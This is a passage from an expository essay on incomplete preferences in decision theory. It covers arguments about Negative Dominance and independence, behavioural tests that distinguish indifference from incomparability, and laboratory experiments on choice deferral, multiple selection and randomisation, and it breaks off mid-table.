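But Lederman proves that it conflicts with independence, the axiom behind the multi-utility theorems. His proof never requires the agent to weigh one value directly against another. We can state the proof with the woman's scores if we assume that she values a lottery at its average when only one score varies.

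1. C = (7, 6) is then as good as an even chance of (5, 6) or (9, 6), since only the family score varies. It is also as good as an even chance of (7, 8) or (7, 4), since only the work score varies.
2. By independence, C is as good as a lottery that gives each of those four futures a chance of one quarter.
3. Improve two of the four. Raise the work score of (5, 6) to get (5, 8), and raise the family score of (7, 4) to get (9, 4). By independence, the new lottery is better than C.
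4. Group its outcomes differently. An even chance of (7, 8) or (5, 8) is as good as (6, 8), and an even chance of (9, 6) or (9, 4) is as good as (9, 5). So by independence an even chance of (6, 8) or (9, 5) is better than C.

However, (6, 8) is worse than C for family and (9, 5) is worse than C for work. If she has a gap between C and each of them, she violates Negative Dominance. Lederman shows that the conflict can arise even if she accepts some trade-offs between the two scores, or does not value each lottery exactly at its average.

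This theorem shows that an agent with gaps of this kind must give up either Negative Dominance or independence, but it does not show that gaps are irrational. Lederman develops a consistent theory that keeps the gaps and gives up independence. The drawback is that a set of expected utilities can no longer represent the agent's preferences.

Francis and Gustafsson think we should give up Negative Dominance instead. They imagine a choice between a job that pays 160,000 dollars with 35 days of holiday and a fifty-fifty chance of two other packages, 100,000 dollars with 55 days or 200,000 dollars with 5 days. On average, the gamble pays 150,000 dollars with 30 days, so it is worse in both respects. Someone who values money and holidays at a constant rate could reasonably prefer the fixed package for that reason, even if she can't rank it against either of the others. The same explanation works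 for C, which gives the woman half a point more for family and half a point more for work than she would get on average from the toss. Under Negative Dominance, she must disregard both advantages because neither A nor B is worse than C overall.

Both of her standards favour C over the toss, so we should expect her to prefer C, even if that preference seems surprising at first. The conflict over C therefore gives her little reason to fill the gaps in her ranking.

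### Two people and a coin

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue against gaps in value by applying Negative Dominance to a case with two people. Suppose the woman and a stranger in another city face the same two possible lives, and a coin flip decides who gets which.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, the woman | A | B |
| Lottery 1, the stranger | B | A |
| Lottery 2, the woman | A+ | B |
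| Lottery 2, the stranger | A+ | B |

Each of them has an even chance of A or B in lottery 1, and of A+ or B in lottery 2. Lottery 2 therefore gives both of them better prospects. A principle that Tarsney and colleagues call *Personal Good* implies that lottery 2 is better overall.

In lottery 1, one person gets A and the other gets B. In lottery 2, both get A+ or both get B. If A and B are incomparable, it seems that one A and one B should be incomparable with two Bs, since only one person's life differs. One A and one B should also be incomparable with two As, and a small improvement to the As should not change that. So no result of lottery 2 is better than any result of lottery 1, and Negative Dominance implies that lottery 2 is not better. We have to reject one of the two principles or accept that A and B are comparable.

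The proof allows for doubts about details by improving only one of the two lives. A similar argument applies to views about whole populations, including the view that adding a person with a certain kind of life makes a population neither better nor worse nor equally good. A later version, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, uses the result to argue against many forms of incompleteness in moral and prudential value.

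People who believe in gaps can reject Personal Good. Some egalitarians do, because they would rather give two people equal lives for certain than give each of them slightly better prospects if that would leave one worse off than the other. One can also doubt that a chance of a good life is good for someone who ends up with a bad one. But Tarsney and colleagues note that neither reason has much to do with gaps, and they think it more natural for believers in gaps to reject Negative Dominance.

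They also show that the two principles conflict even when every outcome is ranked, if there is no limit to how many people might exist. Their example uses an endless list of states. The first contains one person, who has a bad life worth −1. Each later state contains everyone from the previous one, now with good lives worth 1, and a group of newcomers with bad lives. The group of newcomers doubles in size each time, so there is always exactly one more bad life than there are good ones, and the total is −1 in every state. A lottery over these states, with suitable probabilities, gives every person who might exist a two-thirds chance of a good life if she does exist. Reversing all the signs produces a second lottery, in which that chance falls to one third although the total is certain to be 1. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better. If better outcomes are those with higher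 totals, Negative Dominance implies that it is not.

At least one of the principles therefore has exceptions unrelated to gaps. This weakens the argument but doesn't show which principle fails when there are only two people. The job example and Broome's account of vagueness each give an independent reason to doubt Negative Dominance. On every sharpening of "better", A and B each have a definite place in the ranking, and lottery 2 gives each person a better expected life. A supporter of Broome can therefore say that lottery 2 is definitely better, although it is not definite that any of its results is better than any result of lottery 1. Schoenfield's supporters cannot reject Negative Dominance so easily, because it follows from the principle they use to make the sweetened option optional.

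### Irrational preferences and missing ones

All these arguments concern what a rational agent may prefer or which outcomes are better, while Russell's claim is about the preferences people have. Even if one of the arguments proved that preferences ought to be complete, that would not be evidence that people's preferences are complete, since people have other preferences that decision theorists consider irrational. For example, showing that the pizza customer's cycle will cost her money does not make her stop preferring sausage to plain.

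The two might be connected if people with gaps lost so often that they learned to get rid of them. That might be plausible for professional traders, but it is hard to believe about futures, because nobody offers the woman versions of her life in a carefully chosen order, and she could protect herself by remembering what she had turned down.

An agent can meet a requirement to have complete preferences without storing a ranking of every pair of futures. Gustafsson compares preferences to a calculator, which does not store the answer to every sum but can work it out. On his view, she meets the requirement if she would reach a ranking whenever she compared two futures. So we cannot dismiss the requirement just because there are too many futures to think about. She fails to meet it only if, after comparing two futures, she neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them, as in the small-improvement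 argument.

Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) argue in *Small amendment arguments* that such arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice. They suggest that these arguments reveal a problem, if at all, only when the underlying ranking is complete.

Even a successful money pump would not show how the woman should fill her gaps. She would be equally safe from Gustafsson's trader if she ranked every version of staying above every version of going, or the other way round. A machine protecting her from bad trades could use either ranking, but there would be no grounds for saying that the one it used was hers.

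## Which choices separate incomparability from indifference

A machine must find the gaps in the woman's preferences before it can deliberately leave them unfilled, and Russell's machine ultimately has only her behaviour as evidence. The difference between a gap and indifference can also affect what to do. Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, suggests that a policy maker may do well to act at once if people are indifferent, but to wait and inform them if they are undecided.

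### One pick or many

Suppose an observer sees the woman choose research abroad (B) over staying near her parents (A). She may prefer B, or she may be indifferent or find the two options incomparable, and have picked B because she had to pick something. Danan points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that whatever an indecisive person picks from a pair, someone with complete preferences could have picked too. The biggest decisions in a life usually come up only once, so a machine that merely watched her would see a single choice.

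Suppose instead that someone asks her the same question on ten different days, and she picks each future five times. She evidently has no strong and steady preference, but there are at least four explanations:

- She is indifferent, and picks at random.
- She has a gap, and picks at random.
- She slightly prefers one future, but her mood or a lapse of attention often tips the choice.
- She likes mixing, which means that she would rather spread her choices, or leave the matter to chance, than settle on either future.

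Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences*, call such variation a consistent finding. It appears even when people get no feedback, and so have no reason to experiment, and when only one of their choices counts for payment. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, notes that earlier experiments could not establish whether it came from noise, a liking for mixing or incomplete preferences. Qiu and Ong, in *Indifference or indecisiveness: a strict discrimination*, ask people what they would pay to let chance decide. Someone who is exactly indifferent should pay nothing, since either future is as good to her as leaving it to chance. Someone who does pay may have incomplete preferences, or may just like mixing.

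### Interchangeable options

In *Indifference or indecisiveness*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue that choices can distinguish incomparability from indifference if we look at more than one menu. Their method uses all the options a person finds acceptable in a menu, not just the one she picks. As before, A+ is staying and getting an extra 500 euros a year.

| Menu | Acceptable if she has a gap between A and B | Acceptable if she is indifferent between A and B |
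|---|---|---|
| A, B | A and B | A and B |
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A+, B | A+ and B | A+ |
| A, A+, B | A+ and B | A+ |

The standard test of rational choice is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. Under this axiom, if A is acceptable in some menu that also contains B, then A must be acceptable in every menu that contains A and in which B is acceptable. A woman with a gap in her preferences violates the axiom because she accepts A when the menu is A and B, but rejects A and accepts B when A+ is added.

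Eliaz and Ok replace this with a less demanding axiom, the *weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority*. Suppose A is in a menu and, for every option she accepts there, she has accepted A in some menu containing that option. Then she must accept A in this menu too. She accepts A+ from the menu of all three futures and never accepts A when A+ is available, so the axiom allows her to reject A. With a finite set of options, the choices that satisfy this axiom in every menu are exactly those of a person who has transitive but possibly incomplete preferences and accepts every maximal option.

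Their criterion for indifference is that the two options are interchangeable. If she is indifferent between A and B, then any option she ranks above or below A, she ranks the same way against B. We could therefore replace A with B in any menu without changing whether she accepts the swapped option or which others she accepts. In the table's gap column, she accepts B but not A when the alternative is A+, so A and B are not interchangeable and she has a gap between them.

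The criterion works only if the menus contain an option close enough to A and B to distinguish them. If the only other futures were a catastrophe and a life far better than either, A and B would be interchangeable even for a woman torn between them, and we would wrongly conclude that she was indifferent. The small improvement provides a close enough option because it is better than A but perhaps not better than B.

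A more serious difficulty is that people usually reveal only the option they choose, not every option they find acceptable. Suppose someone prefers A+ to A but cannot rank B against either. Asked to choose from each pair, she takes A+ over A and tosses a fair coin for each of the other two pairs. There is a one in four chance that she picks A over B and B over A+. No total ranking that places A+ above A fits those picks, but each of the other three possible results fits one.

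Hidden indifference can also do harm. In an example from Gerasimou, three people must decide between planting trees and building a playground. Anna prefers the trees, and Basel and Cora are indifferent. If everyone has to name one project, Basel and Cora may both happen to name the playground, which then wins by two votes to one. If Basel and Cora could name both projects, the trees would win. Anna would get the project she prefers, and the other two would like the result just as much.

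The obvious remedy is to ask people for all the options they find acceptable, but someone who is indifferent between two options may also be indifferent between naming one and naming both. People sometimes reveal the set without being asked. Gerasimou mentions shoppers who order several products and return all but one, which shows the retailer what they were considering. He also studies a model in which a person chooses only when one option is at least as good as every other, and otherwise puts off the choice. In that model, the woman would accept either future if she were indifferent, and decline to choose if she found them incomparable. A forced comparison removes that evidence because she has to pick one.

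An observer who sees only part of the acceptable set learns much less than one who sees all of it. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) shows that without completeness, testing whether choices fit a stable preference becomes computationally hard and may even require infinitely many observations. The paper proposes methods for observers who see only some of the choices a person would make from a menu.

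### Sequences of trades

Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, agrees that one-shot choices cannot distinguish indifference from incompleteness, so he looks for the difference in sequences of trades. Trading between indifferent options never leads a person to something worse than she started with, but trading between unranked options can. In *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, Mandler (2025) counts two options as indifferent if swapping one for the other cannot turn a harmless sequence of trades into a harmful one. Two options pass this test exactly when they have the same better options and the same worse options, which is again interchangeability.

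To see why, suppose the woman accepts a trade only if she prefers the new option or the two options are interchangeable, yet she ends up with something worse than she had at the start. If she preferred the new option in her last trade, then what she held before it was even worse. If the two options were interchangeable, then her starting option was better than both. Either way, she already held something worse than her starting option before the last trade. The same reasoning applies to each earlier trade, so her starting option would have to be worse than itself, which is impossible.

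This protection fails when options are unranked. She can trade A+ for B and then B for A, which leaves her with an option she ranks below A+. If she had stopped at B, this would not have happened. Because the trade from B to A makes that difference, she is not indifferent between them.

An observer who sees her make both trades can rule out indifference between A and B if her preferences are transitive, because an indifferent woman would have refused to give up A+ for B. But she may have a gap between A and B and still never make both trades. If she follows Thornley's policy, she will remember that she gave up A+ and refuse A. The observer can avoid this by offering her B when she has A+ and, on a separate occasion, offering her A when she has B and has never had A+, since her policy allows her to accept both of these offers.

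If she is reluctant to leave the status quo, her refusals provide the same evidence. Suppose she keeps A when she could have B, and on another occasion keeps B when she could have A+. A total ranking whose order explained both refusals would place A at least as high as B and B at least as high as A+, which contradicts her preference for A+ over A. Yet people also keep what they have because switching is a nuisance or because they are attached to it. According to *Choices without preferences* (2025), a rational analysis of incomplete preferences can help explain several such habits, including status quo maintenance and the tendency to value things more once one owns them. If that is right, the habits are compatible with gaps in a person's preferences, but they are poor evidence of a gap in any particular case.

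### Using how often people choose

Repeated choices might reveal the acceptable set, since someone who finds both A+ and B acceptable should sometimes take each. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) develop this idea in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, asking when a person's random choices could come entirely from indifference, when they could come from a lack of strict preference (which includes gaps in preference), and when they could come from occasionally trying inferior options.

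For the first two explanations, Ok and Tserenjigmid treat an option as acceptable in a menu if the person has any chance of choosing it. The two axioms from the previous comparison then carry over. Suppose the woman always chooses A+ over A, chooses B half the time when it is paired with either one, and chooses A+ and B half the time each when all three are available. Indifference cannot explain this, because she would have to be indifferent between B and A, and between B and A+, while preferring A+ to A. They think it much more reasonable to suppose she is indecisive about B.

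The method counts an option as acceptable in a menu if she sometimes chooses it, however rarely. If she chose A+ over A 99 times in 100, A would still be acceptable next to A+. If she made such slips in every menu, every option would be acceptable everywhere, and her choices would pass the test for indifference between all of them. Ok and Tserenjigmid therefore regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for indifference. Someone who fails it must have another reason for choosing randomly.

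Their account of experimentation makes more use of frequencies. It assumes that a person has a total ranking, chooses the best option most often, and tries inferior ones less often the lower they rank. An even split between two options then means that they rank equally. Suppose she chooses A+ over A 90% of the time, and also chooses it more often than A when B is available, but chooses B half the time when it is paired with either one. Experimentation cannot explain this, because B would have to rank equally with both A+ and A even though A+ ranks higher than A. The slips that made the other test useless do not undermine this one.

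But some familiar models of noise are still hard to distinguish from gaps in a person's preferences. In one standard model, each option has a fixed score, a random error is added to it each time the person chooses, and she picks the option with the highest total. Ok and Tserenjigmid prove that such choices always pass their test for a lack of strict preference. So we can describe the same person as having gaps that she resolves at random or as having a complete ranking that she follows unreliably.

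### Improving one option

So far, the decisive evidence has been that she prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. This is the pattern in the philosophers' small-improvement argument, now used as a test of behaviour. I call this the one-sided test because it improves only one of the two futures.

A person with a single scale can also pass this test if she does not notice small differences. In 1956 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce described choices that depend on a *just-noticeable difference*, a threshold below which a person cannot tell two options apart. If A scores 0, B scores 0.6 and A+ scores 1.2, and the threshold is 1, the woman notices only that A+ is better than A, so she behaves exactly as if her preferences had a gap.

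The same scores can also produce the results that the other tests treat as signs of incomparability. A and B are not interchangeable for her, since she notices that A+ is better than A but not that it is better than B. She might also trade A+ for B and B for A without noticing either loss, and end up with something noticeably worse than she had. And if she picks at random whenever she notices no difference, her choices will have the frequencies that Ok and Tserenjigmid think are more reasonably attributed to indecision. Their theory allows for this, because it counts such a person's noticeable preferences as incomplete. But a critic of total rankings needs to show more than a failure to notice some differences.

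### Improving both options

The two-sided test also improves B, by the same 500 euros a year, and the observer looks for this pattern:

- She chooses A+ over A and B+ over B.
- She has no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A.

Lederman thinks it natural to expect such groups of four when options differ along several dimensions. No single scale with a fixed threshold can produce one. Let *u* be the scale and *t* the threshold, so that she chooses X over Y whenever *u*(X) − *u*(Y) is greater than *t*. The proof takes two lines:

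1. Since *u*(A+) − *u*(A) > *t* and *u*(B+) − *u*(B) > *t*, adding them and rearranging gives [*u*(A+) − *u*(B)] + [*u*(B+) − *u*(A)] > 2*t*.
2. So at least one of the two brackets is greater than *t*, and she must choose A+ over B or B+ over A.

In the example with a threshold of 1, B is at 0.6, so B+ must be above 1.6 for her to notice that it is better than B. But then B+ is more than 1.6 above A, so she would also notice that it is better than A.

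Now take the woman's original scores, with family first: A = (8, 4), A+ = (8.5, 4.5), B = (5, 7) and B+ = (5.5, 7.5). Each improved future beats its own original on both scores but not the other original, so she shows the two-sided pattern. If we try to reproduce it by averaging the scores and adding a threshold, we fail:

| Pair | Woman with two scores | Average, threshold below 0.5 | Average, threshold of 0.5 or more |
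|---|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | A+ | A+ | no preference |
| B+ or B | B+ | B+ | no preference |
| A+ or B | no preference | A+ | no preference |
| B+ or A | no preference | B+ | no preference |

If she can notice the 500 euros when comparing lives of the same kind, she must also notice it when comparing lives of different kinds. The proof shows that no other single scale would do better.

The observer does not need to ask her to compare A and B directly. If her preferences are transitive, the four answers already imply a gap between A and B. If she preferred A to B, she would also prefer A+ to B, and if she preferred B to A, she would also prefer B+ to A. If she were indifferent, she would prefer A+ to B and B+ to A.

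The test also works with some kinds of noise. Suppose the chance that she picks one future over another depends only on the difference between their scores, and rises with it. If she picks A+ over A and B+ over B at least 99 times in 100, the same proof implies that she must pick A+ over B, or B+ over A, at least that often. If she split evenly on both of those last two pairs, that would rule out this model.

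A similar argument rules out scales that give each future a range of values instead of a number, where she prefers one future to another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Suppose A+ lies wholly above A, and B+ wholly above B, but A+ does not lie wholly above B, and B+ does not lie wholly above A. Then the bottom of A+ is no higher than the top of B, which is below the bottom of B+. The bottom of B+ is no higher than the top of A, which is below the bottom of A+. The bottom of A+ would therefore have to be below itself, which is impossible. This fits Chang's view that ranges of values cannot represent parity.

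The test cannot exclude a threshold that varies from pair to pair. Let A and B both score 0, and A+ and B+ both score 0.5. Suppose she notices a difference of 0.1 between two versions of the same life, but only differences greater than 1 between staying and leaving. She will show the two-sided pattern even though she has a total ranking. This is plausible, since similar things are often easier to compare than dissimilar ones.

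If her thresholds for noticing a difference may vary without limit, no pattern of transitive preferences could refute the claim that she ranks everything on a single scale. Every incomplete ranking can be extended to a complete one, and those who believe in hidden preferences could always say that the complete ranking is her real one and that she fails to notice the comparisons it adds. Choices would then never settle the dispute. But those who believe in hidden preferences would have to explain why she notices a difference of 500 euros a year between two lives near her parents and misses one of, say, 2,000 between staying and leaving. The explanation that she has no settled way to weigh family against work is at least as good.

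### What the two-sided test assumes

Even with a fixed threshold, the test works only if her tastes stay the same from one question to the next. Suppose that on some days she gives family a weight of 0.7 and work 0.3, and on other days the reverse. On family days she ranks the futures A+, A, B+, B, and on work days B+, B, A+, A. She has a total ranking every day, but over a month her choices between an A future and a B future vary, while she always picks A+ over A and B+ over B. An observer who pools her answers will find the two-sided pattern and mistake her changing tastes for a gap in her ranking.

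The observer can ask all the questions in one sitting. If the person answering picks B over A+ and A over B+, while still preferring each improved future to its original, no ranking she held that day could explain her answers, because they form a cycle. If she has a gap and tosses a fair coin for each of those two pairs, this will happen a quarter of the time. But people who answer several questions in a row may try to be consistent with their earlier answers. After picking B over A+ on a whim, she may pick B+ over A to match, and the observer will miss the gap.

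She must also learn nothing relevant between choices. If she picks B over A+ on Monday and then hears that her father is ill, her choice of A over B+ on Tuesday may reflect a new judgement of both futures. Answering the questions may also make her think harder about what she wants. Even if she learns nothing, the pattern shows only that she has no ranking now. It doesn't show whether the gap is tentative or lasting, because she might still reach a ranking with more facts or thought.

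The other assumption is that she has no further motive for her answers. She might be exactly indifferent between A and B, but refuse on principle to let money decide whether she leaves her parents. She would still take the 500 euros if she stayed home in both futures or went abroad in both, but would ignore it otherwise. Her choices would then show the two-sided pattern even though she can compare the two lives apart from the money. An observer could repeat the test with improvements she doesn't object to on principle, such as a larger garden at home or a better laboratory abroad. If she is indifferent apart from her principle about money, the garden alone should make her stay, and the laboratory alone should make her go.

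## Laboratory experiments on incomplete preferences

Economists cannot offer people whole futures as rewards, so they have tested for incomplete preferences with headsets, gift cards and small bets. Real rewards give people a reason to answer carefully. It is harder to give people who cannot rank the options a response other than picking one. Experimenters have let people postpone the choice, name several options, skip the question or leave it to chance. But people with complete rankings may also do any of these, for other reasons.

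### Postponing the choice

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) looked for ranges of guaranteed sums that people could not rank against a lottery. They let people postpone choosing, and found evidence that preferences under risk are incomplete. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, list other reasons people might wait. People may have unstable preferences, like to keep their options open or leave things to chance, or need time to learn what they want.

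In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) showed subjects at the University of St Andrews 26 menus, each with two to five headsets. The five headsets in the experiment had similar prices but different strengths. Some had a well-known brand name and few features, while the only wireless one came from a lesser-known brand. One group had to pick from every menu, and the other could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each subject, who then had to choose from it. One subject in four won the headset she chose. Everyone started with £7, but a winner who changed her earlier pick lost £4, and a winner who had postponed lost £1.

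Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, found that 35% of subjects postponed. When people who were free to postpone did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than those of people who had to choose every time. Most of those who postponed behaved less like people with a complete ranking than like people who choose only when one option is at least as good as all the others. They also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness than people who never postponed.

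Some subjects may have paid £1 only for information, because they could try on the headsets before their final choice. Costa-Gomes and colleagues removed this motive in a second experiment, where subjects learned nothing new before the end and postponing cost 50 pence. Even so, someone may pay 50 pence just to avoid the effort of thinking about a difficult menu.

Mistakes could also explain why the free group was more consistent. Suppose a subject has a complete ranking but makes mistakes when two headsets are close in value. If she postpones those choices, she avoids the ones she was most likely to get wrong, and her remaining choices will look more consistent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues also found some evidence that the forced group became more consistent during the experiment, although nobody gave them any new information. Some of these subjects may have had no lasting gap in their preferences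 and just needed to think.

### Choosing several options at once

Gerasimou let 282 subjects choose as many options as they liked from each menu. The rewards were six bundles, each made up of two £10 gift cards for places such as supermarkets, coffee shops and a bookshop. Each subject saw 50 menus and knew that one of them, drawn at random, would count. The payment depended on what she had chosen from that menu:

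- If she had chosen every bundle, she received one of them at random and kept all the cash she had started with.
- If she had chosen only some of the bundles, she now had to name one. She kept all her cash if it was among those she had chosen before, and lost some of it otherwise.
- In one version of the experiment, she could also decline to choose at first, and then name a bundle at the end for a small charge.

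A subject who is indifferent between all the bundles on a menu loses nothing by choosing them all. If one bundle is worse than the rest, she risks ending up with it by choosing them all. The rules are less clear about what a subject with incomplete preferences should do. She might choose every bundle that is not worse than another, or she might decline to choose.

Gerasimou therefore compared each person's 50 decisions with three models: maximising a single utility function, choosing every option to which she prefers no other, and choosing only if one option is at least as good as all the rest. The last two allow gaps, where a person neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Gerasimou (2026) reports his most recent figures in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*. Around 55% of subjects fit one of the models well, with 33% fitting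 a single utility function best and 22% fitting one of the models with incomplete preferences best. The preferences he infers for this 22% often include both indifference and gaps, which lead to different patterns of choice across the menus. He says nobody had documented this difference empirically before.

We should be a little cautious about the 22%. The model in which people choose every undominated option allows incomplete rankings but doesn't require them, so it can fit everyone whom utility maximisation fits. It can also fit some random mistakes that utility maximisation cannot, so some of the 22% may have a complete ranking and have made mistakes of this kind. About 45% of subjects fit none of the three models well. Gerasimou suggests that some of them settled for anything good enough or liked leaving the result to chance.

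The economist Elias Bouacida also let people choose several options. His subjects chose among four paid tasks, and he gave them a small fixed bonus for each additional task they named before assigning them one of those tasks at random. The bonus gives someone who is indifferent between two tasks a reason to name both, which Gerasimou's rules do not. But it may also tempt her to name a task she likes slightly less, so the method is exact only in the limit as the bonus approaches zero. Bouacida could recover the full set of acceptable tasks for 18% of his subjects and put bounds on it for another 40%. With the limiting method, complete and transitive preferences accounted for 40% of the choices he observed, and allowing incomplete preferences or differences too small to notice accounted for no more.

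This is evidence against the view that gaps in preferences commonly cause inconsistent choices. If gaps had led many people to violate the standard axiom of revealed preference, Eliaz and Ok's weaker axiom would have accounted for their choices.

However, four tasks yield only 11 menus of two or more tasks, compared with Gerasimou's 50. With so few tasks, there may be no third one close enough in value to reveal a gap between two others. Bouacida's result is therefore better evidence about why people break the standard axiom than about how many of them have gaps.

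### Delegating the choice to an algorithm

Nielsen and Rigotti tried to let people say directly that they could not rank two options, while giving them a reason to answer honestly. They recruited 639 Americans online and offered them gambles on whether the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it was not, and another paid $11 or $9. Subjects compared each of these two gambles with 25 gambles. For each pair, they could rank either gamble above the other, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them.

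Nielsen and Rigotti rewarded these answers only indirectly. They told subjects that an algorithm would infer from their rankings which gambles they liked, and would then choose for them in a question they had never seen. The algorithm would ignore any comparison that a subject said she could not make, so a subject who guessed instead would risk giving it wrong information about her preferences.

In this experiment, 39% of subjects said at least once that they did not know how they ranked two gambles. But subjects overall gave this answer in only about 3% of comparisons. Those who gave it did so an average of 3.3 times in 50 comparisons, and nobody gave it more than 17 times. Subjects reported indifference slightly more often, in 4.5% of comparisons.

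Participants also seem to have understood the difference between being indifferent and not knowing. When Nielsen and Rigotti asked them to compare a gamble with itself, 93% said that they were indifferent, and fewer than 1% said that they did not know. People tended to report indifference when the two gambles had similar payoffs and gaps in their preferences when the payoffs were very different. When one gamble paid $2 or $14, for example, the average distance between the two sets of payoffs was about 6 for indifference and 9 for gaps.

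The same subjects also made all the comparisons in a version that required them to pick one gamble. They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had reported when they were free to skip. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals may reveal gaps in preferences that people are unaware of. Ninety-five percent of subjects reversed at least one preference, and 98% either did so or reported a gap directly.

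The 98% is much weaker evidence than the 39%. If everyone had a complete ranking but reversed each answer by mistake 14% of the time, only about one person in a thousand would get through 45 comparisons without a reversal. People do make such mistakes. Even when one gamble paid more whatever the word turned out to be, subjects ranked it higher only 89% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they cannot distinguish hidden gaps from random choice.

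A better argument for incomplete preferences comes from the pattern of reversals. The comparisons that people most often reversed were also the ones that other people most often said they could not make, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of 25 gambles. We would not expect these correlations if reversals came only from people clicking the wrong button. But someone with a complete ranking is also more likely to make a mistake, or to say that she does not know, when two gambles are nearly equal in value to her. The correlations therefore show that some comparisons are harder than others, but not that people's preferences are incomplete.

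Letting people skip choices also reduced the number of cycles. Among forced choices, 4.0% violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences that people reported freely. The second figure rises to 3.3% if we also count violations that involve a report of indifference.

Halevy and colleagues object that the method is not strictly incentive-compatible, so a subject might do better by answering untruthfully. They also point out that someone who prefers a mixture of two gambles to either one cannot convey this to the algorithm, so she might say she does not know. Nielsen and Rigotti address the general worry by asking people why they answered as they did. Of those who never reported a gap, 91% said they always preferred one gamble, and fewer than 1% said they did not trust the algorithm.

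### Asking for a coin toss

Experimenters can offer people a mixture of two options and try to find out why some take it, as Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl did in an experiment published in 2019. Their subjects could choose a lottery with known odds, choose a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with unknown contents, or let a randomising device decide between the two. Cettolin and Riedl varied the lottery's odds to find the range over which each subject wanted to randomise, and measured how much people would pay for the chance to do so.

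The payment helps distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a liking for randomising. If a person with complete preferences is indifferent between the lottery and the bet at one set of odds, she should prefer the lottery at any better odds. If she still wants to randomise, she must like the mixture more than the lottery, so she should be willing to pay something for it. Someone with a gap may randomise over a range of odds and pay nothing, because she is only using the device to make the choice. Cettolin and Riedl concluded that gaps explain some of the randomising they saw, and that other subjects like to randomise. However, a liking for mixtures worth less than the smallest possible payment would look the same as a gap, so the method depends on how finely it measures what people will pay.

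Halevy and colleagues avoid asking about payment. They showed 218 undergraduates at the University of Toronto pairs of shapes and let them bet on which shape was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone would rather win the prize than not, so a subject can be unsure how to bet only because she is unsure which shape is larger. In each of 12 rounds, subjects answered three questions:

1. What known chance of winning is as good as a bet on the left shape? The subject can give one number or a range, such as 45% to 55%.
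2. What known chance is as good as a bet on the right shape? Again, she can give a number or a range.
3. Which shape does she want to bet on? She fills an urn with 100 balls marked "left" or "right", and a random ball decides, so she can choose one shape outright or any mixture of the two.

One question from one round determines the payment. If that question is about a known chance, the computer draws a chance of winning at random. If that chance is above the subject's range, she gets a lottery with that chance of winning. If it is below her range, she gets the bet on the shape. If it is within her range, a fair coin decides between them. A subject who states a range is therefore asking for a coin toss at every chance within it.

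Suppose a subject answers "45% to 55%" for both shapes. With complete preferences, this leads to an absurd result.

1. At a chance of 55%, she asked for a coin toss between the left bet and the lottery, when she could have had the lottery outright. If her preferences are complete, she must consider the coin toss at least as good as the lottery.
2. By the same reasoning, she considers a coin toss between the right bet and the lottery at least as good as the lottery.
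3. The main explanation of why people with complete preferences randomise is *convexity*. It implies that if two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of the two. An even mixture of her two coin tosses is therefore at least as good as the lottery.
4. Half the time, this mixture gives her the lottery, which wins 55% of the time. The other half of the time, it gives her one of the two bets at random, which wins exactly 50% of the time because one of the shapes must be larger. Her overall chance of winning is 52.5%.
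5. So she considers a 52.5% chance of the prize at least as good as a 55% chance of the same prize.

If her preferences are incomplete, the argument fails at the first step, because asking for a coin toss shows only that she does not prefer the lottery to the coin toss. The experiment therefore identifies answers that complete and convex preferences cannot explain, even if we assume very little else about how people handle uncertainty.

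Halevy and colleagues found that in 53% of rounds, all three answers were consistent with the subject having ordinary probabilities. But subjects gave at least one range in 41% of rounds, and in 43% of those (about one in six of all rounds) their answers were inconsistent with complete and convex preferences. Most subjects (73%) gave such answers at least once, and 42% did so in three or more of the 12 rounds.

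Two pairs of images show how these gaps differ from indifference. One pair was squares, which people could compare by looking at one side, and the other was rectangles with nearly the same areas as the squares. Subjects were about equally good at picking the larger shape, with 58% right for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. For the squares, they gave each shape exactly a 50% chance of being larger half the time, and gave a range of chances about a third of the time. For the rectangles, they gave each shape 50% only 18% of the time, and gave a range 54% of the time. The share of correct picks alone would not have revealed this difference.

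Subjects may have misunderstood the questions, since it is natural to read "45% to 55%" as a description of how unsure one is rather than a request for a coin toss. However, on-screen text explained how each answer would affect the payment, and people who did well on a quiz about the rules gave answers inconsistent with complete and convex preferences only slightly less often. Of these people, 63% did so at least once. People also spent longer on these rounds. Misunderstanding probably explains some of the result but is unlikely to explain all of it.

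Adeney's experiment on mixing gives less support to gaps. Random choice explained most of the mixing, while incomplete preferences and a liking for mixtures of risks explained only a small part. In Halevy and colleagues' experiment, indifference could explain 32% of the rounds in which subjects mixed the two bets, and convex preferences another 38%. Most mixing in both experiments can therefore be explained without gaps, so the results conflict less than they may seem to. Halevy and colleagues regard the remaining 30% as a minimum for the share due to gaps, because people with gaps may also happen to answer as if their preferences were complete. But random errors can also make complete preferences look incomplete, so the true share could be lower.

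### How common gaps are and where they come from

Most of these experimenters found behaviour that gaps explain better than a complete ranking does. They disagree widely about how many people have gaps:

| Experiment | Sign of a gap | People who showed it | Decisions that showed it | Main rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
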